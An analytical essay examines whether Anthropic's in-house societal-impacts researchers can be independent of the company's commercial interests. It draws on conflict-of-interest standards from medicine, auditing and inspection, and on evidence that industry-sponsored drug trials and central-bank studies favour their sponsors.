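# Can a model developer's own societal-impacts research be independent of its commercial interests?

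## What societal-impacts teams do and why their independence is in question

A societal-impacts team studies how people use the models developed by the artificial intelligence (AI) company it works for, and how that use affects people and society. For example, its researchers may study what work people give to a chatbot, or how using one changes the way people think and relate to one another. The company pays these researchers and holds the records they need. It also sells the product they study, so their findings can help or hurt its business.

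The best-documented societal-impacts team is at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta employ people who do some of the same work.

### Neighbouring jobs in the same company

Several other groups in an AI company do work that can look like societal-impacts research from outside. Safety testers look for the worst a model could do. At Anthropic, much of this testing falls to the Frontier Red Team, which Anthropic says stress-tests systems to find the outermost limits of what they can do. Societal-impacts researchers focus more on what millions of ordinary users already do with the model.

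Product analysts work from much the same records as a societal-impacts team, but they typically study which features people use and whether customers keep paying, and their results normally stay inside the company. Policy staff argue for positions the company has already taken. Anthropic's Public Policy organisation, for instance, covers areas where the company has "defined priorities and perspectives", including export controls and energy costs. Public relations staff look after the company's reputation.

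These are differences of purpose, and in practice the work often crosses them. In an older job advertisement, *Research Scientist, Societal Impacts*, Anthropic told candidates that they would discuss their discoveries in "research publications and policy campaigns". In a newer one, *Research Scientist, Societal Impacts* (2026), it sought people who would use their findings to inform company strategy and policy positions. The boundary with safety testing has also moved. A job notice setting out plans for 2026 places the Frontier Red Team in Anthropic's Policy organisation, but the company has since grouped it with the societal-impacts researchers.

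The overlap between societal-impacts research and public relations is the most awkward. In the foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's president, Daniela Amodei, illustrated the benefits of AI with answers from a study of 81,000 Claude users, which had also asked them what they feared. A finding can be sound and still be useful to a press office, but a separate job title does little to show that research is independent when the same results are also used for policy, product and publicity.

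### Anthropic's team

Deep Ganguli started and leads Anthropic's societal-impacts team. By his own account, he was previously the founding research director of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025), a profile in the technology site The Verge, is the fullest description of his group. Ganguli worked alone at first, when Anthropic was a research laboratory with no products to sell. Esin Durmus joined him in February 2023, a month before Claude went on sale, and her first paper there examined whether chatbots' opinions fail to represent the range of views around the world.

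In those days the team mostly tested models before release and tried to predict how people would behave with them. Then thousands of people, and later millions, began using Claude in ways the researchers couldn't observe. The team built a tool to study this use, and much of its work since has relied on records of what people actually do with Claude.

When Field visited, the team had nine people in a company of more than 2,000. Ganguli described his job as finding "inconvenient truths" about AI, which technology companies have reasons not to publicise, and telling them to Anthropic's leaders and to everyone else. In one early example, the researchers examined Anthropic's own safety monitoring and found that its filters had missed a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. They published the result. Field also noted that the team's work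 is subject to Anthropic's approval, unlike work at the universities and nonprofits that most of the team came from.

In 2026 Anthropic moved the Societal Impacts team into the new Anthropic Institute, led by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company and the friend who had originally wanted to hire Ganguli. Clark became Head of Public Benefit, and *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026) still used that title for him in September. The Institute also includes the Frontier Red Team and the company's economic researchers, while Public Policy remains a separate organisation under its own head. The Institute is part of the company, and Anthropic announced no separate board, budget or legal identity for it at the launch.

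Anthropic (2026) published the Institute's research agenda on 7 May. One of its four parts, "AI systems in the wild", belongs chiefly to the Societal Impacts team. That part includes some questions that could have unwelcome answers, such as whether people's critical thinking degrades as they defer to AI, and what happens to a population's beliefs when much of it consults the same few models.

Anthropic wants the Institute to influence the company as well as report on it. According to the agenda, the Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes", and its work is expected to increasingly inform the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust, which also helped develop the agenda, is a body of trustees who have no financial interest in the company and generally have the power to elect a majority of its board. Uncomfortable findings could therefore reach at least one group that does not profit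 from Claude, although nothing in the arrangement obliges the trustees to act on them.

The team had nine people in December 2025 and may well have grown since, because Ganguli wanted to expand it and Anthropic spoke of expanding all three groups when it merged them. On the team's web page, which gives no headcount, Anthropic writes that the team measures Claude's effect on how people "think, work, and relate to one another" and uses the results "to improve our models and products". According to the 2026 job advertisement, the researcher will "close the loop" between observing Claude's behaviour and improving it.

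Joining the two aims makes sense as long as a better product is also better for the people who use it. If Claude gives poor advice on debt, for example, measuring and fixing the problem helps both users and the company. The aims conflict when a study suggests that some people would do better to use Claude less. The researcher has a publishable result, but changing the product in response may cost the company money. The mission statement leaves open which aim should take priority then.

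### The nearest counterparts

Field found no direct equivalent of Anthropic's team at OpenAI, Meta or its other large competitors, but each has people who study some of the same questions. OpenAI employs economists who study how people use ChatGPT and how it affects work, and there has been a public dispute about their research. Zoë Hitzig, who used to study AI's social and economic impacts at OpenAI, was one of the Anthropic Institute's founding hires. Microsoft researchers have analysed conversations with its Copilot assistant to estimate which occupations AI affects most. Google DeepMind has employed specialists in the ethics and social effects of AI, and Meta has long employed social scientists to study how Facebook and Instagram affect their users.

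Anthropic divides its research on societal impacts between teams. Anthropic's *Economics* presents the Economics team as a group of its own. That team publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, which regularly measures how people use AI across places and parts of the economy. The index grew out of work by Ganguli's team.

### How conversations become a finding

Most of what Anthropic's team knows about Claude's users comes through a tool called Anthropic Insights, originally named Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Clio* as a way to study millions of conversations without having people read them. When Anthropic announced the tool, it compared it to Google Trends, which shows which searches are popular without showing who made them. Clark and the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, co-wrote *Clio*, so the researchers and the company's leadership were closely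 linked from the start.

The method has five steps, which Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lays out:

1. Staff draw a random sample of conversations from a fixed period. In three studies for outside researchers in 2026, each sample held about 250,000 conversations from April and May.
2. A researcher writes a set of questions to ask about every conversation. Anthropic calls each question a facet. Some are open-ended ("what task is the user working on?"), and others call for a number or a choice from a list, such as how many times Claude corrected itself. Ordinary software can answer the simplest ones, such as how many messages the user sent.
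3. Claude reads each conversation in the sample and answers the remaining questions.
4. The system tallies the numeric and multiple-choice answers. It sorts the open-ended answers into clusters of similar ones, and Claude writes a short description of each cluster.
5. The system drops any cluster that contains too few conversations or too few accounts, because a very small group might identify someone.

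The output is a table of descriptions, each with the number or share of conversations that fit it, and the researcher never sees the conversations.

Suppose a researcher asks what type of guidance each person wants, and 5,000 of 250,000 conversations are about disputes with landlords. The table will then have a line such as "seeking advice on a dispute with a landlord" with a share of 2%. If only three people asked about some rare disease, the table will have no line for them. But a reader can sometimes work out what is missing. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration, so the remaining conversation must show high frustration.

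The privacy protection is real, but it makes the work harder to check. Claude is both the subject of the research and a large part of how the researchers measure it. Its answers are interpretations that depend on how the researcher words the question, and errors are hard to catch without access to the conversations.

Field reported that teams across Anthropic also use the tool to see how well safeguards and training are working, and it has become part of the company's safety monitoring. The team has a second source of evidence, Anthropic Interviewer, a system in which an AI conducts interviews. Anthropic used it for the study of 81,000 people, who came from 159 countries and spoke 70 languages, and says their answers also help shape how it builds Claude.

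### Data and money in the same hands

Outsiders cannot easily do this research themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that "a handful of labs" hold the data on how people really use AI, and that researchers elsewhere have two poor options. They can rely on the companies' published analyses, which reflect real use but often address questions the companies chose. Or they can study public collections of conversations, which they can examine freely but which lean towards casual use. Anthropic has tried a third option, letting a few outside groups design studies that it runs on its own data, but the company still decides which groups take part and what leaves its servers.

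Such access is a large part of what draws researchers to the company. Ganguli told Field that he values usage data and privileged information that he could not study otherwise. Two of his recruits were weighing his offer against graduate school at MIT, and their main worry was that a university might leave them freer to publish findings that make AI companies look bad. He answered that in his experience Anthropic let the team publish such findings. I think the recruits correctly saw that they would get better data at Anthropic but would work for an employer with an interest in what they found.

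The size of that interest became public on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares on the stock market. According to Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, nearly 2,000 customers pay the company $1 million or more a year, and the five largest supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Many customers pay by usage and make no commitment beyond the current year, but Anthropic has committed to $637 billion of computing, with minimum payments due however little it uses. A study that persuaded employers or individuals to cut back on Claude would therefore reduce Anthropic's income fairly directly.

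Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that allows for aims other than profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and its stated public purpose. This is a weaker requirement than putting the public first. In The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026), the company's chief economist, Peter McCrory, similarly describes part of his team's work as weighing the public costs of Anthropic's decisions against its commercial interests.

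The researchers have money at stake too. The 2026 advertisement offered between $350,000 and $850,000 a year, and Field noted that stock options in the industry can add millions.

Publishing some embarrassing findings may be good for a developer's business. Ganguli told Field that one of his three reasons for telling the truth was that it builds trust with the public and policymakers. Field judged that Ganguli's team had done perhaps more than any other to build Anthropic's reputation as the "safe" AI company. Publishing such findings is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do with a finding that threatened its sales, which its own employees are best placed to discover.

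## What independence means

Anthropic's societal-impacts researchers have a conflict of interest. In research ethics, the phrase describes the position someone is in, whether or not they have done anything wrong, although in everyday speech it sounds like an accusation.

The most useful definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where companies often pay the doctors and scientists who judge their products. In 2009, a committee of the US National Academies' Institute of Medicine defined it in *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgement or actions regarding a primary interest.

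The primary interest is whatever the professional role exists to serve, which for a researcher is the integrity of the research. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. The committee considered most of these legitimate, and objected only when they outweigh the primary interest as a professional makes a decision. It thought it reasonable for policies to concentrate on money, which may be no more corrupting than ambition but is easier to measure and regulate.

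On this definition, a conflict exists "whether or not" anyone gives in to it. If money does distort a result, the committee treated that as a different kind of offence, such as scientific misconduct. It also noted that people can be influenced without being aware of it, so a researcher's sincere denial is weak evidence that they weren't. Anthropic's researchers have a conflict regardless of what they publish, because the company they study pays them.

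Some professionals respond that others should judge their results and ignore their finances. The committee replied that most people who rely on a result cannot judge it, and that those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. This objection is fairly strong for studies of Claude, because almost nobody outside Anthropic can rerun them.

### Five kinds of independence

A researcher can be free in one part of the work and constrained in another, so it helps to assess each part separately. The United Nations Evaluation Group's *Norms and Standards for Evaluation* (2016) does this for staff who evaluate the UN agencies that employ them. Under these standards, an agency's evaluation office should set its own agenda and publish its reports without undue influence, and its evaluators should have free access to information and not have to fear for their careers. Similar distinctions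 can be applied to research at an AI company.

Agenda independence is the freedom to choose which questions to study. Managers can take it away by rejecting a project or by approving it and assigning nobody to it, and lawyers can take it away too. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes allegations by four Meta employees that company lawyers advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data about children using virtual-reality devices, to avoid trouble with regulators. The four also alleged that Meta deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have protected minors' privacy. Interference with the agenda is especially hard to expose because there is no report to leak if nobody does the study.

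Method independence is the freedom to choose the data, measures, analysis and interpretation. A product manager might press for a shorter study or a more favorable measure, and a reviewer might ask the author to soften the conclusion. The choice of threshold for statistical significance, which determines when a result is treated as more than chance, can also affect a finding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's researchers used a lenient threshold of 0.1 when they measured benefits to wellbeing. In studies of possible harm around the 2020 US election, Meta and its academic partners used stricter corrections, which researchers commonly apply when they test many outcomes at once. One of those studies found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump after people left the platform, which did not count as significant but would have under the looser rule. Each choice is defensible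 on its own, which makes interference with method hard to prove.

Publication independence is the freedom to publish any result as soon as it is ready. Scientists at technology companies generally sign extensive non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. Executives, lawyers and communications staff can refuse permission, demand cuts or delay a paper. Delay can matter as much as refusal, because a study of job losses is much less useful to legislators if it appears after they vote.

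A researcher has career independence if pay, promotion and job security do not depend on what the research finds. The people who set bonuses and decide whom to dismiss can interfere without ever mentioning the research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that Google fired Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract work on problems with large language models. A case like that can make the colleagues who remain more cautious. Company shares create a similar pressure without any manager's involvement, because a researcher who owns them loses money if a finding lowers the share price.

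Data independence means access to the necessary data that the studied company cannot withdraw or shape. The social network X, for instance, told some outside researchers to delete all the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. A company can also hand over records with the important part missing, which is harder to notice. To address this problem, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) has advised since January that when academics write a paper with researchers from other kinds of institution, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. Anthropic's method makes that standard hard to meet, since for privacy reasons even the company's own researchers see tables rather than conversations.

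### The counterfactual test

The five kinds can be combined by asking whether the researchers would have done the same study, reported it in the same way and released it at the same time if its result had hurt the company instead of helping it. If they would have, the company's interest made no difference to that study.

Suppose Anthropic published a study showing that people who look for work with Claude's help find jobs faster. If the study had shown that they find jobs more slowly, managers might have stopped it halfway, the authors might have opened the paper with the one age group that did well, or the company might have delayed the paper until after a product launch. If any of these would have happened, the study fails the test for independence, even if every number in the published version is correct.

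A damaging result sometimes deserves different treatment for reasons unrelated to money. If a study reveals a way around Claude's safety filters, for example, delaying publication until engineers fix them protects the public. The fair comparison is then with a finding that would be just as dangerous to publish but would flatter the company. A company that rushed out embarrassing results to look honest would also fail the test.

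Outsiders can rarely apply the test to a particular study because they see only what happened. Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss a paper in which Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell substantially after the platform banned several key accounts at once. Hate speech had troubled Facebook since its early days, so the company had presumably tried other measures, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no published Facebook research on measures that failed. They suspected that the paper described the first measure that worked rather than the first one tried, but they had no way to check.

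Asking the researchers may not help much either. A study involves many small decisions, and the National Academies committee doubted that even a full review of them would clearly show anyone's motives. Comparisons of many studies in several other industries have found that sponsored research tends to favour the sponsor, but such a pattern cannot establish what happened in any one study.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

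Financial auditors have long dealt with this problem. An auditor checks a company's accounts so that investors can rely on them, but the company pays the fee. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, therefore requires auditors to be independent both in fact and in appearance. The SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* (2000) describes independence in fact as a state of mind in which the auditor is objective and unbiased. Auditors must also appear independent because "objectivity rarely can be observed directly". An auditor fails this second requirement if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially.

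The SEC wanted audits to be good and investors to believe them. It quoted the US Supreme Court's reasoning that accurate accounts are not enough if the public doesn't see them as accurate. If investors came to see the auditor as the client's advocate, the audit might lose its value. The same is true of research on AI. Anthropic might find, correctly, that using Claude does not weaken students' critical thinking, but a school board with no reason to believe the company would be little better off.

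Regulators have since changed the rules, but they still require auditors to appear independent. When the SEC relaxed some details in 2020, its chair still said in *Promoting an Effective Auditor Independence Framework* that "even the appearance of inappropriate influence can undermine confidence".

The medical committee disliked talk of appearances because it feared that people would not consider a conflict real until somebody gave in to it, and that uninformed suspicion would be enough to condemn proper conduct. The SEC's standard differs less than it seems to, because its reasonable investor knows the facts and does not rely on rumour. Both bodies judge the circumstances that outsiders can see.

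Anthropic's team would not meet the standard for appearing independent that applies to auditors. Under SEC rules, auditors can lose their independence if they work for a client or invest in it, and Anthropic's researchers work for the company they study. Their work could still be objective in fact, but an outsider has no good way to confirm that from the published papers.

### Accuracy, candour and transparency

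Independence is easily confused with other good qualities of research. The United Nations Evaluation Group lists independence, impartiality and transparency as separate norms, and in practice research sometimes has some of these qualities without the others.

Research can be accurate without being independent. In the late 1970s, Exxon's research produced strong evidence of climate change and remarkably good predictions of the rise in temperature, but its researchers had no publication independence, and the company chose not to disclose the findings. Independent researchers can also be wrong. Academics in Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Facebook, produced several papers before anyone discovered that a large group of users was missing from the dataset. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that Facebook had left them out on purpose.

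Candour means reporting one's findings frankly, including the unwelcome ones. When Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute, it said the institute would be "reporting candidly" about what the company learns. This promise does not give researchers the power to publish over the company's objection. Researchers at Meta were candid inside the company about Instagram's harm to teenagers' mental health, but the public read their findings because Frances Haugen leaked the documents.

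Transparency means letting others see how the researchers did the work. Before their studies of the 2020 election, Meta and its academic partners publicly posted their hypotheses and planned analyses, and in one of the resulting papers they disclosed three dozen departures from the plan. But Meta had to approve every experimental design. Michael Wagner, the project's outside observer, called this arrangement "independence by permission".

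The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025) requires researchers applying for internal data from large online platforms to disclose who funds their project and, separately, to demonstrate their independence from commercial interests. They can meet the second requirement with a simple declaration, so regulators have little to check.

### Degrees of independence

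Conflicts of interest "are not binary", as the National Academies committee put it. Their severity depends on how likely the secondary interest is to influence a decision and how much harm that would do. Influence is more likely when more money is involved, when the relationship is longer and closer, and when the researcher has more discretion. The harm is greater when many people rely on the result and when nobody independent reviews it.

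By these criteria, a full-time job at an AI company creates a more severe conflict of interest than a single grant to a university. The researcher also has considerable discretion, because they write the questions that Claude answers about each conversation.

Engineering has formal grades of independence for inspectors. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for organisations that inspect products, plants and installations, sorted these inspection bodies into three types according to their ties to what they inspect. Accredia, Italy's accreditation body, describes Type A as a third party totally independent of the inspected item. A Type B body is a separate and identifiable part of an organisation that designs, markets or uses such items. A Type C body is identifiable within such an organisation but not necessarily separate.

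In March 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2026) replaced the three types with two, Type A and Type non-A, to reduce ambiguity. According to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, inspection bodies have three years to move to the new edition, so some are still accredited under the old one.

The *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) from NATA, Australia's accreditation body, sets out the new conditions for inspection bodies. A Type A body must not belong to a company that designs, makes or supplies the items it inspects or similar competing ones. It may share owners or senior managers with such a company only if they cannot influence an inspection's outcome. A Type non-A body may be part of such a company, but the company must separate responsibility for inspection from its other activities. The same person normally may not both design and inspect the same item.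 For both types, inspectors' pay must not influence their results.

A team inside Anthropic could never be Type A for Claude, or for ChatGPT, which is a competing product. Type non-A is the closer match, but in its job advertisement Anthropic asks societal-impacts researchers to "close the loop" by helping to improve Claude, which fits poorly with the rule against designing and inspecting the same item. If other staff made those improvements, the team would come closer to meeting the standard but would lose some of its influence on the product.

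The comparison with inspectors has limits. Inspectors check an item against requirements someone else wrote, so they have little need for agenda independence. They must also keep most of what they learn confidential to the client. A Type A body can therefore be entirely separate from the manufacturer and still have no right to publish its findings, which a single grade for independence would not show.

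### Four cases

To make the definitions easier to judge, the table applies them to particular people. Each person is assumed to have ordinary terms of employment and no protections beyond those described.

| Case | Agenda | Method | Publication | Career | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee picks topics freely but needs approval to publish | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| A tenured professor uses data supplied by the company | Partly | Partly | Yes, unless the data agreement restricts it | Largely | No |
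| An employee has guaranteed publication and owns company shares | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | No | No |
| Executives want a damaging finding released | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The first employee has agenda independence, but it may not last. After the company has blocked two or three papers on a subject, most people would stop proposing it without a manager having to forbid it. The employee has only partial control over method, because a reviewer who can refuse publication can also make approval conditional on a gentler interpretation.

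The tenured professor can publish findings that embarrass the company without losing the job, but can study only what is in the records the company supplies and may not know what is missing from them. Neither the professor nor the employee has data independence, though many readers would call only the professor independent. The employee can ask the engineers how they collected the data, and so may even understand it better than the professor does.

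Guaranteed publication protects the third researcher's result only once it exists. Before then, the shares give this researcher a reason, perhaps unconscious, to choose a safer question or a more flattering measure. The strength of that incentive depends on the company. The medical committee used the example of a small biotechnology firm, whose shares may soar or become worthless after one clinical trial. A single study of how people use Claude would rarely have that effect on a company of Anthropic's size, so the incentive in any one study is probably weaker. Selling the shares would remove this incentive, but the researcher would still depend on the company for promotion.

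In the last case nobody tried to stop the researchers, so the release gives almost no information about their freedom. They might have all five kinds of independence or none. The executives may have wanted the finding released because it made the company look honest, or because it supported a regulation they favoured.

A finding can embarrass a company and still help it, as the report on Anthropic's missed spam accounts may have done. In the counterfactual test, "hurt" therefore has to mean harm on balance, as judged by the company's leaders. Better evidence of publication independence would be a finding that executives wanted to keep private and the researchers published anyway.

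## The argument that employees cannot be independent

A conflict of interest creates only a risk of distortion. A stronger argument holds that a company's employees cannot study it independently at all, however honest they are. The argument has four premises:

1. The company gains or loses by what the findings say.
2. The company controls the researchers' pay, their data and their permission to publish.
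3. Such control shifts findings towards the interest of whoever holds it, even when nobody commits misconduct.
4. No available safeguard removes the shift.

If all four claims hold, employees' research will favour their employer, whatever the researchers intend. It is fairly easy to check whether a company has money at stake and what it controls. The claim that control shifts findings is about how people behave in general, and the best evidence for it concerns drug companies and central banks. Whether a safeguard can remove the shift depends on its details.

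Even a well-documented shift would not quite justify the word "cannot", because many of the individual studies might have had the same results whoever employed the researchers.

### Which findings help the company

The simplest argument is that favorable findings help a company sell its products. Bak-Coleman and colleagues make this argument about technology companies in general. They list published work in which Meta argued that Facebook's features help people grieve, improve longevity and reduce inequality, and they note that AI companies promote their products' promise in farming, medicine and science. Each finding may well be true, but a reader who sees only findings like these will get an overly positive picture. A study showing that Claude saves lawyers several hours a week would likewise help Anthropic sell Claude.

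Anthropic holds that responsible behaviour can also be profitable. A company spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that Anthropic wants "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". This fits Ganguli's remark that telling the truth builds trust with the public and policymakers. A hospital choosing between two chatbots may well prefer the one whose developer publishes its faults, assuming the other has faults too. But candour does not always earn trust. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

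A more cynical reading is that alarming findings advertise a powerful product. If Anthropic reported that Claude could do most of a junior analyst's job, legislators might worry, but employers would see a reason to buy it. The website The State of AI partly agreed, writing that "doom talk has been good for Anthropic", but it doubted a theory that a resignation ahead of the company's share offering was a publicity stunt.

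If talk of catastrophe helped to sell Anthropic, we would expect to find it in the company's pitch to investors. Readers of its October 2026 S-1 filing disagree about how much the filing contains. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, called the warnings perhaps the wildest from any company preparing to go public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was trying to sound as normal as possible and was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. A filing is an imperfect test, because a company that leaves out a serious risk may be sued. Still, if Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic does not expect alarm to appeal to every audience.

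In the same filing, Anthropic told investors that its statements about AI policy could bring it "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The possible consequences include investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. Anthropic nevertheless expects to keep speaking out about AI policy.

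Lawyers put many remote dangers into such documents, so the warning does not show that a backlash is likely. It also concerns advocacy and executives' statements, and does not single out research. But a politician who dislikes Anthropic's views on regulation is unlikely to judge its study of job losses separately. The company can already lose business by displeasing the government. In February, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let them use its models for all lawful purposes. The filing warns that the resulting dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases.

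Anthropic's commercial interest in publishing bad news therefore depends on what the news is. A finding that Claude is powerful enough to unsettle the job market frightens people, but it also makes the product look capable. A finding that people who rely on Claude get worse at their work, or gain very little from using it, does not. Anthropic has a much clearer interest in not publishing findings of this second kind, so its record of publishing them would be better evidence of whether its research is independent than its record of publishing on catastrophe.

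The first premise is true, but it supports the argument less than it seems to. Readers of Anthropic's research on employment can't be sure whether the company would prefer a large effect or a small one. This makes any bias harder to correct for than in a drug company's trial, where readers know which way to discount the result.

### What the company controls

The second premise accurately describes Anthropic. It is unclear how much power the company's control of pay, data and publication gives it over people its competitors would gladly hire.

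The fullest public account of an insider's reasoning comes from outside the societal-impacts team. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help design Claude's character. He explained the decision at length in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), and a commenter asked why he was comfortable taking shares. If he came to think that Claude was unsafe to train further or release, saying so could cost him a great deal of money.

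Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, but said the sum was too large to turn down casually, partly because he could donate it and partly because he valued security, freedom and being able to help his family. He planned to accept the shares and the conflict for now, and to reconsider as he learned more about the job.

Another Anthropic employee wrote in the same discussion that the value of their shares was a tiny fraction of the pressures on their judgement. They thought their social circle, a secure high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know mattered more. A reader objected that people are not aware of everything that influences them, much as the National Academies committee had warned. The employee conceded that outsiders had no particular reason to believe the claim.

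If the employee is right, paying researchers in cash would remove one of the weaker pressures and leave the stronger ones in place. Giving the money away does not solve the problem either, because someone who intends to keep nothing may still want the share price to rise for the sake of the charities. According to one comment, Anthropic matches share donations from its relatively early employees three to one, on up to half of their holdings.

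The best reply to the second premise is that these people can leave. Carlsmith planned to manage his finances so that he could quit comfortably, and said that serious limits on his public writing would be a strong reason to quit. One researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, made headlines around the world, and spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Managers who want to avoid another such resignation have a reason to let a prominent researcher publish.

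Resigning does more to protect the researcher than the research, because the records and the unfinished study stay with the company. The researcher also normally loses any unvested shares. Other AI companies can offer similar pay but have the same kinds of control, while a university offers more freedom but no access to the data. Being able to leave easily gives a well-known researcher some bargaining power before a dispute, but it gives much less to a junior colleague whose resignation nobody would report.

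An employee may need the company's approval to publish on some subjects but not others. Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he would get its approval for writing about his own work there. He could write freely about anything else, including AI, if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He used this freedom at once in the essay, which he showed to the company's communications staff before publishing it. He put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in the double digits, and said that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk.

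Under Carlsmith's terms, a societal-impacts researcher could predict the end of the world without approval, which few employers would tolerate from a new recruit. But the researcher would need approval to publish a table about how people use Claude, and producing such findings is the researcher's job.

Insiders accept these limits for various reasons. Ganguli wanted the data. Carlsmith had written about the development of advanced AI for years and wanted direct contact with it. He also thought that AI companies could do some useful things better than outsiders, such as sharing credible evidence of danger. He judged Anthropic's overall effect on the world to be positive in expectation, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. These are good reasons to take the job, but a researcher who takes it for these reasons is still under the company's control.

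### Evidence from drug trials and tobacco

Researchers have tested the third premise most thoroughly in medicine, where published trials usually list their sponsors. The standard method is to collect many trials, sort them by sponsor and count how often the results in each group favour the product.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that had made such comparisons for drugs and medical devices. The comparisons covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

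Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 in every 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harmful side effects, and the confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93 was too wide to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

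Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other trials on most standard checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments and whether they kept track of them. Sponsored trials did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. However, their conclusions matched their own results less often. A reviewer using the usual checklist would have passed these trials and missed the bias.

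This comparison has a weakness, because companies may pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. Scientific American's *Industry-sponsored drug trials more likely to report positive results* described a study in which 85% of industry-funded trials were positive, against 50% of government-funded ones. The industry trials tended to come later in a drug's development, when more was known about whether it worked, which might explain part of the gap.

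In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) compared trials that tested the same pairs of psychiatric drugs against each other, some paid for by the maker of one of the drugs and some not. A drug appeared substantially more effective when its own manufacturer paid. Because the drugs were the same, sponsors' skill at choosing effective drugs cannot explain the difference. Selective publication accounted for an important part of it. This is the best evidence here that sponsorship itself changes the results readers see.

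Most of this research concerns funding, whereas a societal-impacts team consists of employees. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* is more relevant because it separates sponsored trials by whether any author worked for industry. The results favoured the sponsor in 301 of 329 trials with such an author (91.5%) and in 63 of 80 without one (78.8%). Companies may have assigned their own staff to the most promising products, so the employees did not necessarily cause the difference.

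Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite evidence that scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer, and that reviewers with money from the soda industry were much more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity. Reviewers collect no new data. Those with and without industry money can draw on the same published studies, so the difference in their conclusions can arise from which studies they include and how they interpret them.

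Studies do not always find an association between industry sponsorship and positive results. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a protocol for a study of abdominal surgery, counted 11 earlier studies in surgical fields, of which five found the association and six did not.

The evidence from research on statins, which lower cholesterol, is mixed. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that, in research done before trials in people, the estimated benefit was nearly three times as large in studies without industry money as in those with it, although only three studies were funded by industry alone. But *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* found that every company-funded study of whether statins were worth their price reached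 a favourable conclusion.

A plausible explanation is that the two kinds of study have different readers. Early laboratory work helps a company decide whether to fund expensive human trials, so the company needs accurate results. Cost-effectiveness studies help it persuade others to buy the drug. If this is right, an AI company's research may be most reliable when its own engineers depend on the results, and least reliable when the audience is customers or legislators.

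### Central banks judging their own policy

Central bank economists are the closest parallel to an in-house team. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought huge quantities of bonds to support the economy, a policy known as quantitative easing. Their own economists then studied whether it had worked.

*Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared the main estimates of central-bank staff and academics across 54 studies of quantitative easing in the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area. The central-bank papers reported larger effects on output and prices and used more positive language in their summaries. All the central-bank papers found a statistically significant effect on output, compared with half of the academic papers. The gap remained when the researchers accounted for the type of economic model and when they looked only at papers published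 in journals.

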